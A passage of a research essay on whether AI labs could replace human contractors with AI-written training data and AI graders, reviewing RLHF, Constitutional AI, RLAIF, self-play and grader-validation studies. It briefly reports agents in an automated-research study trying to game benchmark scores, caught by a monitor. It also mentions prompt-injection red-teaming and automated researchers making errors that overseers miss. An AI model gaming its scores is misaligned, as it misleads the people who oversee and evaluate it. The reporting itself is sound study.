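Forethought replies to this kind of skepticism by distinguishing a trained network from the method that trained it. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but AlphaZero, a method that learns by playing against itself, mastered both games. Researchers developed the transformer for text and later found that it worked for images, sound and robot control. People learn physics and medicine with brains that evolved for very different purposes. Forethought argues that if automated researchers found a method that learned as efficiently as a person, it would probably work for jobs they had never studied.

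A lab could test this entirely within a data center by developing the method on mathematics and coding, trying it on unrelated digital tasks such as specialized accounting software, a complicated video game or a government computer system, and keeping the versions that did well on both. The author is unsure whether training a model from scratch could become as efficient as human learning, but expects some combination of better training, synthetic data and learning on the job to reach that efficiency.

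Reed had already considered a version of this reply in May and doubted that a lab could compare two learning methods without a varied set of real problems to test them on, like the one evolution had. Forethought's proposed tests partly address this objection, because the range of digital tasks is large and AI could extend it, but less so where success depends on how patients or customers respond.

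The historical examples show that a learning method can move to a new field, but each of those fields also supplied its own practice material. AlphaZero could play as many games as it needed and determine the winner from the rules. When researchers applied the transformer to images, they already had large collections of images. The essay allows for this by predicting that AI will need at least some data about each job. The disagreement is then over how much data it would need, who could provide it and how the lab would know that the training had worked.

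### Paying people to record their work

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a well-known scenario of rapid automation, assumes a great deal of paid human work shortly before the AIs take over. It describes a fictional company whose AI surpasses human researchers within a year. In January 2027 the company produces large amounts of synthetic data, but it also pays people billions of dollars to record themselves doing long tasks. A footnote calculates this as $4 billion a year, for 20,000 full-time workers at $100 an hour for 2,000 hours each. If each task took a month, they would record 240,000 in a year.

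In *AI 2027*, the company has automated coding by March, and its AIs are producing environments to teach the skills they still lack, including research taste. In June, removing the company's remaining human researchers would slow research by 50%, but this figure covers only its own staff, not the people it pays for recordings. By September the AIs have narrowed the gap between human and AI learning. Although the size of the recording workforce is a plot assumption rather than a measurement, the scenario does not show a lab reaching automation on synthetic data alone.

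Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, expects a much larger need for human expert data. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, quotes him as predicting "mind-stretching amounts of human expert trajectories" for every field and skill. A trajectory is a step-by-step record of someone doing a task. Spreading the 20,000 workers from *AI 2027* across 500 occupations would leave a lab with 40 in each, which Patel would presumably consider far too few.

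Spending more money would not necessarily get labs more of the experts they need. Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, a company that builds RL environments for several frontier labs, told Transformer that a shortage of human expertise severely limits this work. One of the company's projects trains models to resist prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. The tasks have to come from experts in such attacks, and McIntyre says there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire". He has an interest in presenting these people as scarce because he sells what they produce, but a lab cannot train an elite hacker in a few weeks.

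McIntyre also thinks that recordings of experts at their jobs are too unstructured for current training methods, although this could change. If he is right, the workforce in *AI 2027* would need people to turn its recordings into usable tasks, unless the lab first found a better training method.

In the same article, Tom Reed extends his argument to AI research, which he had largely set aside in May. He says that designing experiments, coordinating research teams and running huge computing clusters are also skills that people learn through experience and seldom write down. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, he expects a lab would need months of recordings to begin, its first attempt would fail, and such delays could add several years. The TSMC example is a stronger argument against an explosion that depends on better chips than against one that uses only software.

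Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, told Transformer that "the market economy will find a way". His claim is more plausible for common skills than for rare ones. A lab can probably find another thousand programmers by raising pay, but higher pay would mostly move the best red-teamers from one lab to another.

### What contractors could not supply

The dispute mixes two kinds of data that a walkout would affect differently. Patel, McIntyre and *AI 2027* mainly discuss expert work that a lab can buy, such as a recording, a task or a grader. Reed's essay is mostly about what happens when someone uses a product in the real world. A physician under contract can write a rubric for advice about warfarin and record how she would review the patient's chart. But she cannot tell the lab how many patients in a particular hospital will stop taking the drug after reading the advice,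 so the lab would have to get that information from the hospital.

A strike by contractors would cut off the data they produce for labs but leave institutional records largely unaffected. A hospital could refuse to share its records while its doctors kept working for the lab in their spare time. Some data needs the consent of both worker and institution, such as video from a camera that a doctor wears on the ward.

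Forethought considers whether companies would share their data a bigger uncertainty than how long collecting it would take. A firm that hands over its records may help its competitors, and current business customers expect AI companies not to train on their data. Forethought thinks most companies would eventually agree if the resulting AI worked only for them, and that competition would put pressure on the rest. Reed expects owners of such data to have much more power than they realize and urges them to use it. Contractors would gain little whether companies agreed or refused, because they do not control the records.

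### When a walkout would do the most harm

Both sides expect a shortage of data to matter in the run-up to automated research. If a lab were 12 months from automating its research and a walkout made the remaining work take 50% longer, automation and everything that depended on it would come six months late. Later in the explosion, the same slowdown would delay a three-month advance by six weeks.

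Forethought's 50% illustrates a different problem, and nobody has estimated the figure for a walkout, which could be much lower. The scarcest data in this phase concerns research taste, which a lab's own researchers are better placed to provide than outsiders. Contractors who write tasks in software, mathematics and computer security could do more damage by leaving, because training in these fields, according to the author, carries over well to AI research. Losing McIntyre's red-teamers might therefore affect a model's ability to do AI research as well as its defenses against attack.

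Forethought's essay lists ways AIs could fix their own weaknesses, such as writing demonstrations, tests, rubrics and environments. It notes that human experts can help with all of them until the experts become obsolete, "fairly deep" into the explosion. A walkout before then would remove help that the essay assumes will be available, but a later one would make almost no difference to research.

The two essays lead to different predictions about contractors during deployment. Forethought estimates that a thousand people in each job could record more than 300 years of experience in four months. A lab that needed so few recordings could do without most members of a large profession, and only people in very small professions could delay it by refusing to take part. It would still have to learn some highly specific roles by shadowing the only person who did each one. If Reed is right, learning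 those jobs would take much longer, but even a lab with every contractor it wanted would have to wait for its customers.

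## Experiments that replace human raters and human-written tasks with AI

A lab that lost its contractors would probably first try replacing them with its own models. Researchers have tested such replacements since 2022. In some experiments, a model replaces the human rater in choosing between two replies. Others train a model on tasks that no person demonstrated or, in some cases, even wrote. People still did part of the work in all of these experiments, which is easy to overlook when reading only the headline results.

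### From forty contractors to sixteen principles

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, using the work of 40 contractors. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and ranked model replies to about 33,000. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's replies to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, to the full GPT-3 with 175 billion. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

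OpenAI also trained GPT-3 separately on two collections of public language datasets, which people had compiled for other research purposes. Against a common baseline, these two models won 27% and 30% of comparisons, while InstructGPT won 73%. Much of the difference arose because the contractors' examples covered the kinds of requests customers made.

Anthropic then replaced human judgments of harm with a model's in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The process started with a model that human feedback had already made helpful. Given prompts designed to draw out harmful replies, such as a request for help getting into a neighbor's wifi, the model wrote a reply, criticized it under one of 16 written principles and rewrote it. A new model learned from the rewritten replies, then wrote two replies to each prompt, and another model picked the one that better fitted a principle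 drawn at random. These choices served as the preference data on harm, and the rest of the training was ordinary RLHF.

Crowdworkers found models trained on AI comparisons about harm less harmful than models trained on human ones, with little loss of helpfulness. The training used 182,831 AI comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. People wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and a model wrote the other 140,335 after seeing examples. The researchers wrote the principles the AI used to judge harm, and contractors from Surge AI made more than 18,000 comparisons to test the models.

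The test also favored AI feedback. The older human comparisons came from a period when crowdworkers tended to reward evasive refusals, while the new testers were told to prefer replies that engaged with the question. Some of the AI feedback's advantage may therefore come from newer instructions rather than a better rater. But AI feedback also makes instructions easier to change, which is a real advantage. A lab can rewrite a principle in an afternoon and have a model relabel everything, whereas new instructions to human raters make their old comparisons less useful. When heavy training led the model to answer hostile questions by telling people they were "valid, valued, and cared for", the researchers rewrote some of the principles after someone read the replies and noticed the problem.

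Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google made a cleaner comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. Using the same prompts and pairs of replies, they trained one model on human labels and another on labels from a larger AI model, then had people judge the results. They showed the larger model each pair twice, in opposite orders, because models tend to favor a reply based on its position.

| Result | Before feedback training | Human feedback | AI feedback |
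|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to those of the starting model | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to those of the starting model | – | 64% | 63% |
| Replies judged harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

In direct comparisons, evaluators preferred the model trained with AI feedback 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful replies, a statistical tie. Combining human and AI labels did no better than human labels alone. AI feedback still worked when the labeling model was no larger than the model being trained, with a 68% win rate for summaries. Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

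They also tried having the labeling model score every new reply from 1 to 10 during training, without a reward model. Summaries from this version beat the starting model's 74% of the time. During a walkout, a lab using this method wouldn't need a fresh set of comparisons whenever its chatbot changed, because the labeling model reads each new reply, although it may still misjudge unfamiliar ones.

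The experiment also used human labels to choose the labeling model's instructions. The researchers tried several sets of instructions and used the ones that brought the model's labels closest to existing human labels. A lab training a model for a job that nobody had ever rated would have no such labels to guide the choice.

### What the same money buys

*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) gives the human and AI methods the same budget. Giving them the same number of comparisons would understate how cheap the AI ones are. The paper prices a human comparison at $1.30, based on 2022 crowdworker costs, and a synthetic one at about one cent for conversations and two cents for summaries. A thousand dollars therefore buys 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 synthetic ones for conversations. For the synthetic conversations, a small model plays both the user and the assistant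 and writes two possible final replies. A larger model votes 32 times on which is better, and the majority decides.

The researchers trained three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on each kind of data. At every budget up to $1,000, synthetic data matched or beat human data. Most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars, and spending more added little and sometimes made results worse. Human data barely helped at $1,000 but helped a great deal at $13,000, which paid for 10,000 comparisons. At that budget, it beat the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of the three models, but it didn't do so on summaries for any of them. One model, Llama, won 59% of comparisons with reference summaries after training on human data and 72% after training on synthetic data.

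Small amounts of human data could make a model worse. Another model, Qwen, won 41% of the summary comparisons before any training and about 20% after training on 230 human examples. It needed around 6,000 examples to get back to 41%.

A frontier lab has far more than $1,000 to spend, so the point where synthetic data stops helping matters more to it than the low price. Banerjee and colleagues think the limit comes from the quality of the synthetic data, which all came from one small model. A frontier lab's best model would probably write better data, but the experiment can't show how much better. The human data was also weak by a frontier lab's standards, since the comparisons came mostly from crowdworkers or Reddit users rather than physicians. One widely used human dataset did much worse than another even after cleaning.

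Another AI model judged the results, and it may have the same biases as the synthetic data. Two of the researchers checked it on 50 comparisons for each task and found that it agreed with each of them about as often as they agreed with each other. On summaries, however, they agreed with each other only 60% of the time, so the judge needed only about 60% agreement to match them.

### The last tenth

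The researchers also split a $13,000 budget between the two kinds of data, and the mixtures nearly always did worse than the better kind alone. This seems to contradict an earlier experiment in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (Ashok and May, 2024), where adding a very small amount of human data to synthetic data reliably helped.

"A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way" used eight human-written datasets to study how well models check claims against a text and answer questions about a text. The study kept the number of training examples fixed and replaced a growing share of them with examples from GPT-3.5. On almost all the datasets, replacing the first 90% made a model only slightly worse, but replacing the last 10% made it considerably worse. With 5,000 training examples, making just 125 of them human-written reliably improved performance over using only GPT-3.5 examples.

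Ashok and May also estimated how much synthetic data would match the gain from 200 human examples. They fitted a logarithmic curve to performance at several synthetic dataset sizes. On this curve, each additional point of performance requires multiplying the data by a constant. On WANLI, a dataset of claims, matching the human examples would take about 17,000 additional synthetic ones on average. On FairyTaleQA, a set of questions about children's stories, the average was more than 280,000, but the median was about 37,000. When a curve is nearly flat, matching even a tiny gain takes an enormous amount of data, and Ashok and May warn against taking the figures literally.

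The two experiments are compatible because they tested different mixtures of human and synthetic examples. Banerjee and colleagues spent 95 to 99% of the money on people, but people supplied only about 13 to 43% of the helpfulness examples because synthetic ones are so cheap. Ashok and May saw the steep decline only when people supplied less than 10% of the examples. Their examples also had to match facts in a text, whereas Banerjee and colleagues used preferences between replies.

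The last tenth of the human data may have helped partly because people wrote all the test questions. GPT-3.5's questions were longer and copied more of the text's wording, while people tended to ask about something near the beginning of the text. Ashok and May reduced this problem by training on some datasets and testing on others, and human data still helped. But people had written those tests too, so a few human examples may have helped partly by teaching the model how people ask questions. That would still be useful for a chatbot that people use.

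Even the training sets counted as fully synthetic had some human input. GPT-3.5 generated the data from human-written texts, and its instructions included examples from the human data. Removing all human input could therefore have a larger effect than the one measured.

These results are mostly good news for a lab facing a walkout. They suggest that losing nine-tenths of its supply of human data might do little damage, but that losing all of it would hurt much more. However, 125 examples are few enough for a lab's own staff to write in a few days. A physician on staff could write them for warfarin questions, though the lab would need a similar expert in every field where its models lacked examples.

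### Sending only the hard cases to people

A lab could also get more out of a few human labels by choosing where to use them. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to find the comparisons that a model is most likely to get wrong and send only those to people.

First, GPT-4o labels which reply in each pair is better, using a task description, some principles and a few examples. A reward model then learns from these labels. For each pair, the program subtracts the reward model's score for the rejected reply from its score for the reply GPT-4o chose. A large positive gap means the label fits the pattern in the rest of the data. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of −2 means the chosen reply has only a 12% chance of being better, so GPT-4o may well have made a mistake.

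The program sorts the pairs by this gap. It reverses the labels on the pairs with the most negative gaps, since those labels are very likely wrong, and sends people some of the uncertain pairs just above them. To train the next reward model, it keeps the labels that look most reliable, drops many of the doubtful ones and includes several copies of each human label so that the AI labels don't outweigh the human ones. It then sorts the pairs again and sends people another batch. After several rounds, the latest reward model labels the whole dataset.

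In the warfarin case, GPT-4o might usually choose the reply that mentions the drug interaction but once choose a friendlier reply that leaves it out. That pair would have a small or negative gap, so a physician would see it. If GPT-4o always chose the friendlier reply, the reward model would learn the same preference and the gap would be large and positive. Routing therefore finds a model's inconsistent mistakes much more easily than its consistent ones. To help catch the consistent ones, Xu and colleagues also have people check a sample of the pairs that look safest, amounting to less than 0.1% of the data.

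Human labels for 6% of the pairs raised the reward model's accuracy on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. On summaries, human labels for 7% of the pairs raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Correcting 6% of the labels could directly add at most six points, so most of the gain must have come from applying the corrections to similar pairs and filtering out bad labels. The researchers then trained chatbots on the different sets of labels and had another model compare their replies with those of the starting model.

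| Labels used for training | Win rate, dialogue | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| All from GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% human labels chosen at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% human labels on selected cases | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Accuracy on dialogue rose from 75.0% to 75.7% after five rounds with no human labels, but reached 87.7% with human labels. Filtering and retraining could not correct the model's mistakes without new information from people.

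The few human labels matter so much because AI labels tend to repeat the same mistakes. If GPT-4o misjudges a certain kind of medical advice, another 10,000 of its labels will contain the same error, but a few dozen from a physician could correct it throughout the dataset. Similarly, Ashok and May may have gotten their results because the first human examples supplied what GPT-3.5's examples consistently lacked.

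The accuracy figures are probably too optimistic for projects that collect new labels. Banerjee and colleagues cite only 63% agreement between human annotators on Anthropic's original helpfulness data, so a reward model that matches about 90% of human labels is probably learning from labels much more consistent than new ones would be. The method also took its corrections from the same pool of labels as the all-human version, rather than from people judging difficult cases for the first time.

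Routing would change who could disrupt a lab. Suppose a lab wants 100,000 comparisons and each takes a physician ten minutes. Labeling all of them would take about 16,700 hours, but labeling 6% would take 1,000, which five salaried physicians could do in five weeks. The lab would need far fewer people, but they would have to judge cases that a good model gets wrong and a generalist might too.

### Finding an answer and checking one

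Experiments on tasks go further by trying to do without human demonstrations. They rely on answers often being easier to check than to find. Working out by hand which two numbers multiply to 8,051 takes a while, but confirming that 83 and 97 do takes only a few seconds. This difference lets a model learn things that nobody has shown it. If it solves a problem once in 100 attempts, 500 attempts will produce about five correct answers. A reliable check can identify them, and training on them makes the model more likely to succeed next time.

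DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is the best-known example. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a pretrained model, using problems in areas such as mathematics and coding, where a program could check the answer. The model learned to write long solutions and correct itself along the way without human demonstrations of how to reason. People had still written many of the problems and decided the correct answers. The model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1, the version it intended people to use, on a small set of readable examples before the reinforcement learning.

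*Absolute Zero* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) removed the human-written problems as well. A single model both sets and solves short programming puzzles. For example, it may have to predict what a small program outputs for a given input, or find an input that produces a given output. Running the program shows whether the answer is right. The model gets no reward for setting puzzles that it always solves or never solves, so it tends to set ones that are hard but possible. People still chose the types of puzzle and supplied the programming language. The survey by Chen and colleagues classes this kind of training as "zero-data" self-play, though it still starts from a model pretrained on human text.

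The advantage shrinks when a check sometimes accepts wrong answers. Suppose again that a model makes 500 attempts at a hard problem and gets five right.

| Wrong answers that pass the check | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 in 100 | 5 | about 5 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 5 | about 50 | 91% |

Because the model solves so few of its attempts here, even a grader that catches nine in ten wrong answers would produce training data that is mostly wrong. If the model solved half of 500 attempts, the same grader would accept about 250 correct answers and 25 wrong ones. A weak grader therefore does the most damage on the hardest tasks, which are also the ones a lab needs in order to make progress.

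Most advice to patients can't be checked automatically. A model can write a rubric for a warfarin question, but if it lacks the information that some antibiotics strengthen warfarin's effect, it may leave this out of both its answer and its rubric, because checking the answer requires the same knowledge as writing it. The survey describes a study of literary translation in which models revised their own work. The revisions mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, with smaller and less consistent gains in how fully they conveyed the original meaning. The survey also cites evidence that models without outside feedback largely fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse. According to the survey, almost all new systems of this kind rely on an external signal, such as a program that runs the code or a search that finds a source.

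Models can still take over much of the task writing if people define what counts as success. For example, in Petri, an open-source tool for testing how models behave, a short instruction describes a kind of bad behavior. An AI auditor invents a new situation that might provoke it and holds a conversation with the model, and another AI scores the conversation against a rubric. One instruction can produce any number of tests, but if the instruction or the rubric describes the wrong behavior, every test will share the mistake.

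### What happens when models learn from models

If models wrote most of the training data, each generation would learn from the one before, and rare knowledge could gradually disappear. Researchers call this model collapse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text and then trained each successor on the previous model's output. The text got worse from one generation to the next, but more slowly when they kept some of the original text in the training data.

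For example, suppose one in 100 patient questions is about newborns, and a model that imitates the questions perfectly writes 100 new ones. There is a 37% chance that none of them is about newborns. If that happens and the next model is trained only on those 100, it will not learn to write such questions, and neither will later models trained only on its output.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that labs do not usually throw away their old data. When the researchers added each generation's output to the original human data instead of replacing that data, the collapse did not occur. In the example, the question about newborns would stay in the training set no matter how many synthetic questions the lab added.

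This makes a walkout unlikely to cause collapse, since the lab would still have its old data. Checks also help, because a lab that keeps only correct answers is filtering its model's output rather than simply copying it. Ashok and May's models still performed reasonably well when all their training examples were synthetic, and they suggest that this was because GPT-3.5 had generated them from varied human texts. But the old data would not cover anything learned later. If a new antibiotic came on the market after the physicians had left, the archive would not show how it interacts with warfarin.

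### Automated researchers with human-made tests

The experiment closest to an automated lab comes from Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent methods for correcting bad behavior in other models. The researchers chose ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and revealing private information. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing methods, training a small model for about half an hour at a time and sharing their results.

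The agents' score was the share of the gap to perfect behavior that a method closed. Raising a benchmark from 60% to 80%, for example, closed half of the gap. The researchers combined three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one of them scored zero overall. On all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the researchers kept hidden from the agents.

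For comparison, the researchers used Surge AI to recruit 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety research, who were paid $150 an hour and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents' cost was similar or lower, since a full 48-hour run with five agents cost about $960 in model use, while one human idea could take eight hours and cost $1,200.

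The researchers acknowledge that the contest was uneven. People had to submit an idea without testing it, while the agents could test and improve theirs. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 methods with noisy scores, so it partly reflects luck. The human participants may have been less skilled than researchers at frontier labs, who also have more time and resources.

A second test gives better evidence about whether the agents needed outside ideas. The researchers ran 30 new searches that each began with one of the human ideas and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and both groups reached similar scores. In another test, giving five agents five different human ideas made their methods more varied at first, but this variety disappeared after about 20 attempts and the results were no better. On tasks with a clear score, outside experts' initial ideas seem to have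 added little.

People still decided what the score would measure. The researchers chose widely studied failures and took the benchmarks from years of published work. For each benchmark, they read about 25 examples and 25 model responses to check that the answers were correct and that the benchmark tested the right behavior. When agents optimized a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests, so the variety of human-made measures was essential. The researchers also note that benchmarks need to be chosen again as models improve.

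A method was supposed to fail if it damaged the model's general abilities, but the test could detect only large drops. On an instruction-following benchmark, the reported methods lowered the score for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The methods all passed because the drops were within the margin of error. A monitor also caught agents trying to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting the same model in case it scored higher by chance.

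These problems were noticed because the failures could be measured well. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that much of alignment research lacks good measures of failure. On tasks that are hard to supervise, automated researchers could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other AIs notice, even if none of the AIs intended to deceive anyone. A lab might then be confident that a new model was safe when it wasn't. If this is right, automating research would increase the need for people who can build and check these measures, though they could be either contractors or staff.

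In a final test, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked Claude Sonnet 5 to create training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early Opus model scored 65% on a set of Petri tests, close to the released model's 72%, with only 2,400 examples built from templates and public datasets. In 2023, Meta had used more than 1.4 million human comparisons to train Llama 2-Chat. But the early Opus model had already learned from other training, including some supervised training on relevant behavior, and the test covered only ten failures.

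Every model in these experiments started with earlier training. The labeling models at Google and the model that wrote synthetic conversations had already been trained to follow instructions, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Absolute Zero started from models trained on vast amounts of human writing. This is a realistic starting point for a lab whose contractors suddenly walk out, because the lab would keep its trained models. The experiments are a much weaker guide to a permanent loss of contractors, since none of them followed a frontier lab's models through several generations without new human data.

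## Experiments on whether AI can judge expert work and research

A lab that trained its models without outside experts would still have to check whether the training had worked. The replacement experiments often left this evaluation to people. Anthropic, for instance, still used contractors to test its constitutional method. A walkout by outside experts could therefore end their evaluation work as well as their training work. Researchers have tested whether models can take over evaluation in office work, medicine, software and research.

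### What agreement with experts can prove

Researchers usually validate an automatic grader as Banerjee and colleagues did, by checking whether it agrees with experts about as often as the experts agree with each other. If it does, they conclude that the grader is about as good as an expert.

A simple calculation shows the limits of this method. Suppose that every reply about warfarin is either acceptable or not, and that each physician judges 80% of replies correctly, with independent mistakes. Two physicians agree when both are right (64% of the time) or both are wrong (4%), for a total of 68%. An equally accurate grader whose mistakes are also independent would match a physician 68% of the time too. A perfect grader would match her only 80% of the time, because she is wrong about the rest, and a grader that is right 70% of the time would match her 62% of the time. A 30-point difference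 in accuracy therefore produces only an 18-point difference in agreement. If the physicians all favored longer replies, a grader with the same bias would make the same mistakes and so agree with them more often.

Comparing the grader with a settled verdict from several experts is more informative. In *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), two physicians separately judged whether AI replies to Japanese patients met each criterion in a rubric. They agreed on 75.6% of 911 items, and a group that included other physicians settled the disagreements. On a scale from 0 to 1 that weights met and unmet criteria equally, the two physicians' agreement with each other was 0.756, while the best automatic grader's agreement with the settled verdicts was 0.851.

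However, the grader had not beaten the physicians. The lower figure compares two fallible judges, while the higher one compares a judge with a corrected answer key. Against that key, the physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898. The key favored them because it included their own verdicts, so the grader was probably close to a single physician. A panel would be harder to match, since a majority of three physicians would be right 90% of the time in the simple calculation.

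### Professional work in 44 occupations

In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), one of the largest tests of this kind, OpenAI recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write tasks based on their own work, such as a financial forecast or an engineering design. The tasks covered 44 occupations and took a professional about seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared a model's work with a person's without being told which was which. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons.

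Each comparison took more than an hour, and OpenAI collected nine per task for each model. At that rate, testing one model on 220 tasks takes about 2,000 hours, or a full working year for one person. OpenAI therefore built an automatic grader from GPT-5. It agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Random guessing would score 50% on this measure, so the grader's improvement over chance was only about three-quarters as large as the experts'.

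The grader agreed with experts less often on work by OpenAI's stronger models, which fits earlier evidence that models favor their own output. It also could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, including some that required internet access. Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider the grader a full substitute for experts. Experts also agreed with each other less often about stronger models, whose work was harder to tell from a professional's.

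A later paper, *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), found a similar pattern. Human and automatic scores on business problems had a correlation of 0.54, and only 40% of the paired scores were within ten percentage points of each other. The automatic scores were also 6.4 points higher on average. The researchers report that independent human graders agreed with each other about as closely, which suggests that the automatic judge is comparable to a human grader but that the grades themselves may be unreliable.

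Some tests use the average of several human graders instead. In *SteuerLLM* (2026), a study of German tax law, the graders disagreed substantially about individual statements, but the automatic scores had a rank correlation of 0.718 with the graders' average. The test covered only 59 statements, so it is modest evidence that a model can approximate a panel in a specialized field.

### Medical advice and who writes the criteria

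For HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for judging replies to health questions, and GPT-4.1 checks each reply against them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written search summaries, independently tested the grader against 6,200 of OpenAI's physician grades. The grader scored 0.707 on a scale like the one Hisada and colleagues used, close to OpenAI's published 0.709. But the physicians had graded only 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations. Of the 41,180 criteria the study then used to grade Google's summaries, 85% were specific to one conversation. The grader might do worse on those, or better if they are more concrete.

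*JHealthBench-L* suggests what can happen when the grader works but the criteria are wrong. Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan and compared the new rubrics with a plain machine translation. For patients on warfarin who need another blood thinner for a short time, the translated version referred to one type of heparin, which the researchers replaced with another to fit Japanese practice. A grader could apply the translated criterion correctly and still mark down a reply that was right for a patient in Japan.

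The two versions ranked 18 models in much the same order, but 17.7% of the verdicts flipped on criteria whose wording had changed, compared with 7.3% when the same grader repeated its work. A lab that only wanted to know which of two models was better might not notice the problem. If it used the verdicts for training, it would reward some wrong advice.

Fixing the criteria took less expert work than writing them. GPT-5.5 drafted the changes with sources, and specialists rewrote only 4.4% of the criteria from scratch. Physicians who had not worked on a case then reviewed its criteria without knowing which wording came from the model, and approved 93.6% of them. AI can apparently do most of the drafting when physicians have already decided what a good answer should cover. The study is weaker evidence about new medical problems, for which no such rubric exists.

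### Code that passes its tests

Software tests avoid disagreements between graders, but they check less than a human reviewer would. Reed's doubts about a lab's own tests drew on this problem, and METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured it. Four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 code changes by AI models without being told who had written them. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified. Some of the rejected changes were merely untidy, but others broke other code or failed to fix the bug.

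The maintainers were not perfectly consistent either. METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68%. METR treated this as the highest score a model could reasonably get, so a model with a 34% approval rate received an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the models' approval rates were 35 percentage points below their automatic test scores before the adjustment and still 24 points below after it.

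The newest model in the study dates from 2025. Each model had one attempt, while a human programmer would normally revise her work after a review. METR suspects better prompting could fix many of the problems. It also found that the gap had been growing, but the trend was no longer statistically significant when it included only the best model at each point in time. The study shows that tests made models look more useful than they were in 2025, but it gives little indication of how large the gap is now.

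### Research without an answer key

An automated lab would also have to judge research, for which there may be no tests. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found two teams with unpublished papers and gave each paper's research question to AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model use, and computing power for experiments. The teams then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for a conference.

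The agents handled all the engineering, but Kirgis and colleagues gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They criticized the choice of data and conclusions that did not follow from the evidence. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar problems. Kirgis and colleagues knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Each review took days of an expert's time, so they could study only two questions.

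The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the authors and never recommended accepting a paper over dozens of rounds. The agents responded to criticism by adding caveats rather than changing course, which may be why they failed. But the reviewers' record doesn't establish that AI can judge research, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have the same record. A proper test would also give the reviewers good papers and check whether they accepted them.

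Conference reviewers would be a poor standard for such a test, because an AI reviewer could match their decisions and still be wrong about many papers. Kirgis and colleagues describe experiments in 2014 and 2021 in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would have disagreed on 37.5%.

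*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) compared an AI judge with experts on ten pairs of AI-written research reports. The judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. The judge also chose the same report as the majority of five experts in eight of the ten pairs. With so few pairs, the judge's true rate of agreement with an expert could plausibly be from 54 to 80%, so the result does not establish that it was better than an expert. The judge and the experts were also choosing the better report, which is easier than determining whether a report's findings are true.

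### Training against a grader

All these tests measure how well a grader judges work that nobody produced to score well with it. The grader's errors matter more in training, because the model also learns from replies that the grader mistakenly scored too high. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality reward over-optimization.

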